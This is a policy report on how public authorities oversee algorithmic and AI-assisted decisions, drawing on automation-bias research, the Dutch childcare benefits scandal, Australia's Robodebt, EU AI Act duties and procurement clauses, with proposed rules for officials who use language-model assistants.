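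In a second experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an often-stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction again made no difference. The researchers call this tendency selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might return as memories of the scandal fade.

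Selective adherence would be hard to see in an authority's statistics. If officials rejected 15% of flags against Dutch-born families and 5% of flags against an equal number of immigrant families, the overall rejection rate would be 10%, the same as if they had rejected 10% in each group.

Records from real systems mostly show how often officials agree with the software. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers may have been accepting recommendations without checking them, or the system could have been wrong in about 5% of cases and officers caught those errors. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which is true. Mistakes matter here because a score that is too low may leave a victim without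 protection.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the legal power to change a category but rarely did, because they had too many clients, too little training and no clear rules on when to use the power. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from higher authorities, so advisers in those offices might have left mistakes uncorrected even when they spotted them.

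Performance targets can prevent human oversight just as a ban on it would. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but management measured how many they issued, and many staff sent notices out without checking them properly.

Interviews give a more favourable picture. Snow, in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, asked frontline officials how they used algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring it was the next most common response, and simply deferring to it was rare. This supports the view that officials can be trusted to think for themselves, but the findings rely on officials' own accounts, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment described their own behaviour inaccurately.

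### Overseeing language models

There is much less evidence on how officials oversee language models, although many authorities now use them. At the British Home Office, experts checked only a tiny share of the AI-written asylum summaries. Caseworkers may catch other errors, but only if they go back to the original interview.

A summary is harder to oversee than a score because its most serious fault may be an omission. An official who doubts a score of 87 at least knows there is something to question. If a summary omits the sentence explaining why a claimant left home, the official won't notice unless he has read the file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

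The closest test comes from universities. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to oversee a language model that marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the model tended to make mistakes, or to focus on borderline answers.

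The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities and how the model reached its marks, to contribute something worthwhile, and to talk to other overseers. The workshops were about the design of a screen, so they didn't measure how many errors each approach would catch. Overseers who look for a model's typical mistakes may miss new kinds that appear after an update.

### What might improve oversight

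An official can write down his own view before he sees the software's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, and some radiologists already read a scan before they see the AI's findings. This is awkward for fraud flags, because the official receives a file only because the software flagged it. To get around this, an office could mix in some unflagged files and hide the scores until he has decided. Officials would then spend part of their time on files that nobody suspects, though they might also find fraud that the software missed.

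**Limiting the workload.** The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants organisations to give overseers enough time, with the amount depending on the decision. An official who handles 200 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has just over two minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one official can do 45 a day, so the office needs four or five. The evidence that time pressure worsens automation bias comes partly from aviation, but the workload calculation applies in any setting. An office that can't pay for the extra officials can't rely on human review as a safeguard.

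Research cited by the EDPS found that people rely less blindly on a system if they have seen it fail during training. The tenant's office could show new officials a dozen past flags that turned out to be wrong, including some caused by short-term guests. This is cheap, but it doesn't eliminate automation bias and would help little in an office that forbade staff to override the system.

Two officials can decide one after the other or separately. The EDPS notes that separate decisions reduce the first official's influence on the second. But a second reviewer adds little if both are bad at finding errors. Suppose each independently catches one wrong flag in ten, and either can stop a suspension. Together they catch 19%, or 57 of the 300 wrong flags, so the other 243 people still lose their benefit.

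Airport security software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener misses it, the software reveals it at once. This keeps screeners alert when real threats are rare and shows how many of the inserted images they catch. A benefits office could similarly seed its caseload with invented files that contain a known mistake, provided that this could not suspend a real person's benefits.

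If the office planted 40 wrong flags and its officials rejected four, the estimated detection rate would be 10%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. The office would also have to plant correct flags, because otherwise officials could pass the test by rejecting every flag.

An auditor could thoroughly investigate a sample of the decisions by phoning the claimants and checking the records, then compare the results with what the officials decided. Unlike an agreement rate, this shows which decisions were right. However, the check comes after the harm, and people outside the sample benefit only if the office looks for others with the same problem. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that cover different groups, with closer checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

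Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and airports. It supports trying these measures in a benefits office, but it can't show how much they would help there.

### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", so someone will have to decide whether a particular oversight arrangement is effective. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to do this.

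An auditor could use a checklist to find out quickly and cheaply whether officials have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. The tenant's office could probably meet all three points within a month, and its officials might still catch only one wrong flag in ten.

The alternative is an experiment in which officials oversee the system for a set period while researchers record which errors they find and whether they correct them properly. This measures the quality of oversight directly, but it requires people who know how to design such studies. A good result in one city may not hold in another with different claimants and a heavier workload, and it is unclear how often an authority should repeat the test after the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment where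 a checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one available.

Both methods are hard to use when nobody knows the right answer. It is usually possible to find out whether a second adult still lives at an address, but much harder to say whether a household deserved a warning instead of a suspension, or whether a hiring decision was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that an overseer may not be bound by the software company's idea of fairness, and that views of the correct outcome can shift over time. Without an agreed correct outcome, it is difficult to prove that automation bias led an official to a wrong decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable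 way to prove it.

This is a problem for the tenant if she has to show that her official deferred to the score. But her case is easier than most because he made no enquiries at all. She could point to that failure instead of trying to prove what he was thinking.

### Institutional oversight or individual review?

Green wants governments to stop treating human oversight as the main safeguard. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. The more discretion a decision needs, and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the weaker the case for using it. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to show through experiments that people could provide it, testing laypeople first and then the staff who would do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green takes as his model a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts,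 that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

By this standard, software could calculate a simple tax bill with little human involvement, but an office with discretion over suspensions could not use an untested fraud score in its decisions. The AI Act requires less, since a public body has to describe its oversight arrangements in its fundamental rights assessment but doesn't have to prove that they work. Green's test would probably have helped the tenant, because a short trial would have shown that officials couldn't tell a visiting brother from a hidden lodger.

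The proposal relies heavily on the people who approve the plan. A city council might readily accept a harsh fraud system, because benefit claimants are a minority and fraud is unpopular. Green would ban some uses outright, which deals with the worst cases but not with systems that are merely careless. The council would also be approving the system as a whole, so it would not find out that the tenant's brother had moved out.

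The best argument for individual review is that it sometimes works very well. The staff who checked the air-passenger matches in *Ligue des droits humains* found that most were wrong, so they were not simply approving the software's output. Bainbridge's paradox applies less in such cases, because reviewers who can consult other records don't have to do the software's calculation better than it does. However, these results don't show how many wrong matches the staff accepted.

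The two approaches are compatible, because Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions and the EDPS recommends public evaluation and approval as well as human oversight. An authority mostly has to choose how to divide money and staff between them. The evidence favours Green on what an authority should do before it buys a system, since it has little reason to assume that its officials will catch the errors. Once the system is running, though, someone has to find the information the software lacks. In the example of 1,000 flagged files, a short call to every household would probably protect more of the 300 innocent claimants than asking an official to examine the scores more closely.

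## What a public body has to do when it uses AI in decisions

A public body that uses AI in decisions has to combine its duties under administrative law, data protection law and the AI Act in one procedure. A Dutch and an Australian benefits scandal suggest which parts of that procedure matter most. Officials took part in both, and much of what they did would have been wrong even without software.

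### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents qualified. It used a risk classification model to choose whom to check. The model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but couldn't see why a score was high. One of the model's categories was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), later fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly because the administration had unlawfully used nationality in the model from March 2016 to October 2018.

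A high score only led to a check. The way the administration recovered money afterwards ruined families. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs herself, it often demanded the whole year's benefit back, and it refused a payment plan to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the demands for full repayment until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax administration. The government resigned a month later.

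Better oversight of the model would have solved only part of this. Even if it had flagged only parents who had made a mistake, a mother who had failed to pay €200 of her own share might still have had to repay €12,000. She needed an official who could ask her for a proportionate amount, and a letter that told her what she had done wrong.

Repairing the damage has taken years. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed almost 70,000 parents and recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains official answers to questions from the lower house of parliament. Victims received €40,400 on average after a full assessment. By then the operation had cost about €6.9 billion of its €11.3 billion budget. Courts had ordered the compensation office to meet 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them.

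The number of victims is disputed. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites seven sources of the newspaper NRC who say that the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The government wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027, but Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation was handling about 300 claims a month when it needed to handle at least 675. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti's *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026) questions the government about a ruling, published in November 2026, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children.

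Parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law in 2020, and since June 2026 the benefits service has been introducing letters that explain its calculations more fully. In a letter of August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP, 2025) also asked the tax administration for a plan to test its other selection tools against several conditions. The administration must check for discrimination in advance and at regular intervals, and selection may have significant effects on a person only after meaningful human intervention. The administration delivered its plan on time that December, according to the AP's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

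### Robodebt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI. It was a hand-coded system, in the terms of *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026). It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, although Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and lived on a benefit for the other 13. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, the formula gives an overpayment of (1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all. She earned nothing while on the benefit, so she owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

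In 2021 federal judge Bernard Murphy found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt failed because its formula didn't match the law. Anyone could understand the formula, so opacity was not the cause. Government lawyers had warned about the mismatch before the scheme began, and any official who compared the formula with the statute could have seen it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would not have prevented the failure, but a duty to establish the facts before demanding money might have.

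The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, and Australia was still working on one in 2026. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is leading the government's effort. A bill by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, would make federal agencies assess risks and explain automated decisions, and would generally stop them from automating discretionary judgements. The bill was before Parliament in September 2026, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the legislation-tracking site OPAX.

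Compensation has moved faster. About 125,000 robodebt victims are due to receive tax-free payments (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), and Parliament passed the necessary bill that month (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). But in October, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the government was about to resume other automated welfare penalties, which it had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of an error-riddled IT system. The department promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

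### A fraud score from purchase to appeal

If the tenant's city replaces its fraud score with a newly developed system that comes onto the market in January 2028, the AI Act's duties for benefits software will apply to that system at once.

The city's lawyers should first list every item of data the software uses, with the legal provision that allows its use and the benefit condition it helps to check. If either is missing, the software must stop using that item. The lawyers should also compare any rule in the software with the statute, a check that Robodebt needed. Since the SyRI ruling, they must also be able to show that the scoring is proportionate. Some critics think no fraud score can meet these requirements. Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* gives officials and judges arguments against using such systems at all.

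The city must complete its data protection impact assessment before it processes any data, and its fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. It could legally do both after signing the contract, when changing the software is expensive. It would do better to draft them before it invites bids, and to test the software on closed cases whose outcomes it already knows.

**Staffing** needs depend on how many households the software flags, which the city controls by setting the threshold. If the software flags 200 households a month and a proper check takes 45 minutes, including a phone call and a note of the result, officials need 150 hours a month, or slightly more than one full-time post. If the city can pay for only half a post, it can raise the threshold until the software flags half as many households.

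One letter can give notice that the city uses AI and start the hearing:

> Our software selected your file for a check because the address register shows a second adult at your address since 2 March. We have not changed your payments. Please call or write to us by 28 March to tell us whether this person lives with you permanently. An official will consider your answer before we decide anything. You can ask us to explain how the software affected our decision.

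The tenant could reply that her brother is staying for six weeks. If the official still suspended the payments, he would have to write to her again and state the legal condition and the facts he relied on.

The city should keep its records until nobody can challenge the decision, which may be much longer than the AI Act's six months. The Dutch compensation office had to assemble files years later, some more than a thousand pages long, and in 2025 it needed 91 days on average to redact and supply one, according to the Tweede Kamer.

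The table sets out the whole procedure. A "right" is something the tenant can enforce herself, while a "regulatory duty" is one for which the city answers to a regulator.

| Step | What the city does | Document that proves it | What requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Finds a legal provision for each item of data and checks the software's rules against the statute | Signed list of data and provisions | Right: she can challenge unlawful processing or an unlawful suspension |
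| Purchase contract | Secures explanations, logs, test results and notice of updates | Contract and acceptance test report | Mostly good practice |
| Impact assessment | Assesses the effects on data protection and fundamental rights, and registers its use of the system | Both assessments and the database entry | Regulatory duty |
| Staffing of oversight | Gives trained officials the authority and time to reject flags | Written mandate, training records, workload calculation | Regulatory duty; the calculation is good practice |
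| Notice | Tells her that it uses the system in decisions about her | Dated letter | Regulatory duty, and possibly a right |
| Hearing | Lets her answer before it suspends payments | Note of her answer and what the official made of it | Right, usually under national law |
| Reasons | States the legal condition and the facts | Decision letter | Right, usually under national law |
| Review | Has someone reconsider the case, and looks for others with the same error | Decision on her objection; list of files rechecked | Right to a review; looking for other cases is mostly good practice |
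| Logging | Keeps the inputs, score, software version and the official's checks | System log and case file | Regulatory duty for the system's logs; keeping the rest is partly good practice |

The tenant's clearest rights start at the hearing. The choices that can harm thousands of people at once are made before then, and at that stage she depends mostly on a regulator or on the city being careful.

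### How a purchase contract can defeat both requirements

Few rules govern what the contract must say about explanations or human control, but without such terms the city can hardly take the later steps. If a confidentiality clause lets the supplier withhold which data raised a score, the city can't explain the score to the tenant, and the official handling her case can't check it. If the supplier can update the software without notice, the city's test results soon apply to a version it no longer uses.

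Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that authorities usually leave such matters to suppliers and should write them into their tenders instead. They propose five groups of requirements:

- explanations, including who gets them and when
- human control, including the points at which a person must confirm a result
- users' skills and workload
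- records that trace each decision to people and software versions
- limits on how the system may change, and approval of updates

An authority would turn each principle into a requirement and then into a clause. The clause could set a minimum that every bidder must meet, a criterion for comparing bids, or a condition that the authority tests before accepting the system. For case-handling software, Abbasi and colleagues suggest requiring that an official can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision.

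The tenant's old system could have met that clause. Her official was free to reject the score, and a log would have recorded an 87 followed by a suspension. Abbasi and colleagues see the danger themselves, warning that controls can exist and still be unusable because of a poor screen or too little time. Their study is conceptual, so it doesn't show how suppliers would respond in a real tender. A stricter clause might read:

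> For each flag, the system displays the facts that raised the score most, with their source and date. Before the city accepts the system, ten of its officials each review 40 test files, of which 20 contain a false flag. If they miss more than a quarter of the false flags, the supplier revises the display and the city repeats the test.

A supplier could fairly object that the result also depends on how good the officials are, so this clause requires a better display and a new test rather than a penalty.

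The city should also make sure it can get hold of the model. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained Rotterdam's welfare fraud model after records requests and months of negotiation. A city that only sends files to a supplier's server and receives scores back might have nothing to hand over to journalists or a court. The supplier can keep its code secret from competitors if an independent auditor may inspect it, but the city shouldn't sign anything that stops it from telling a claimant which of her data counted against her.

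A small city may have too little bargaining power to insist on all this, but it could buy jointly with others or refuse to buy. For software already on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the contract may be the city's only way to get this information until August 2030.

### When officials use a general-purpose assistant

Many officials now have an assistant that runs on a language model and can summarise a file, answer questions about it or draft a letter. In the German district of Bergstraße, about 1,100 employees work with one called Business GPT, according to *KI im Amt* (2026), a guest article in the public administration newspaper Behörden Spiegel. The article names the supplier and includes an interview with the head of the district, so it is better evidence of how widely staff use the tool than of how well it works. In Britain, the Home Office has introduced AI summaries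 for caseworkers who handle asylum claims.

The procedure for the fraud score assumes that the city knows when it starts to use AI in decisions. With an assistant, an official can start by typing a question. On Monday he asks it to translate a payslip, and on Friday he asks whether a claimant's story sounds credible. Nobody has assessed the second use, and the supplier may never have intended it. An authority therefore needs rules for each task:

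| Task | A sensible rule |
|---|---|
| Translating or rewording | Allowed, but the official checks names, dates and amounts |
| Summarising a file | Allowed as a guide to the file; the official opens the documents behind every fact that decides the case and looks for evidence the summary left out |
| Drafting a decision | Allowed only after the official has written down the legal condition and the decisive facts |
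| Rating credibility, risk or eligibility | Forbidden, unless the authority has gone through the full procedure for a high-risk system |

The official should also save the assistant's output in the file whenever it influenced a decision. Otherwise a judge can't find out where a mistake came from. Most of these rules are good practice, but they help the authority meet its duties to examine cases carefully and give honest reasons.

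Checking a few summaries afterwards is not enough. If an assistant leaves out a decisive fact in 2% of summaries and an office produces 1,000 a month, twenty claimants a month are at risk. If the office checked 0.3% of the summaries, the share that experts at the Home Office checked, it would read three. The chance that all three would be fine is 0.98³, or about 94%, so the office would probably conclude that the assistant makes no such mistakes. It would have to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

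Rystrøm and colleagues treat agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, as a separate category from general-purpose models. An office that uses an agent could start making solely automated decisions by changing one setting. If the agent summarises a file, drafts a suspension and sends the letter unless an official stops it within a day, every decision the official doesn't look at is solely automated.

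### Do the duties cost too much?

Understaffed administrations have a serious objection to these requirements. Faber (2026), in *Was der EU AI Act für die Verwaltung bedeutet*, warns that the AI Act could seriously hold back German town halls, which hope that AI will help them cope with a wave of retirements and a chronic shortage of skilled workers. *Bremsklotz Berlin* (Faber, 2026) describes a survey in which 97% of German mayors called digitalisation important or very important for their town's development. AI was spreading fast among local authorities, but tight budgets and bureaucratic requirements held them back. Junge Bürgermeister*innen, a network of young mayors, is more cautious about the benefits. Its *KI fürs Rathaus* (2026) says that AI can simplify routine work but can't replace missing money or staff.

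Delaying a useful AI tool also harms people. If a tool could cut the wait for housing benefit from eight weeks to four, spending a year on assessments would make everyone who applied that year wait four weeks longer than necessary. A town with ten office staff may have nobody who can write a fundamental rights assessment. It might give up on the tool, or its officials might quietly paste files into their private chatbot accounts, which would be worse than using an approved tool with imperfect paperwork.

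The objection is weaker than it looks for the tools these administrations most need, because sorting post and translating documents trigger few of the AI Act's duties. The hearing and the statement of reasons take the most time for each case, but a benefits office must usually provide them whether or not it uses AI. If these steps make using a fraud score too slow to be worthwhile, the expected savings depended partly on skipping them.

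Doing this properly also costs little. At 200 flags a month and 45 minutes each, the city needs 1,800 hours a year, or €90,000 at €50 an hour. If 30% of the flags are wrong, that is €125 for each of the 720 households whose payments it might otherwise wrongly suspend. Compensating three families at the Dutch average would cost more than the full €90,000. The comparison is rough, because the Dutch families suffered far more than a suspended payment and the software was only one cause.

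Testing before purchase can save money as well. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. In 31 cases governments doubted that the system was effective, and 31 systems were already in use when governments stopped them. A trial on old files might have exposed some of the faults more cheaply. The study looked only for systems that governments had stopped, so it can't show how many fail overall.

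The administrations are right about duplicated paperwork. If a hundred cities buy the same fraud-scoring software, it makes little sense for each to investigate its training data. They could share one thorough assessment and each add a short one on its own claimants, staff and complaints procedure. That would leave them more time to phone the people the software flags.
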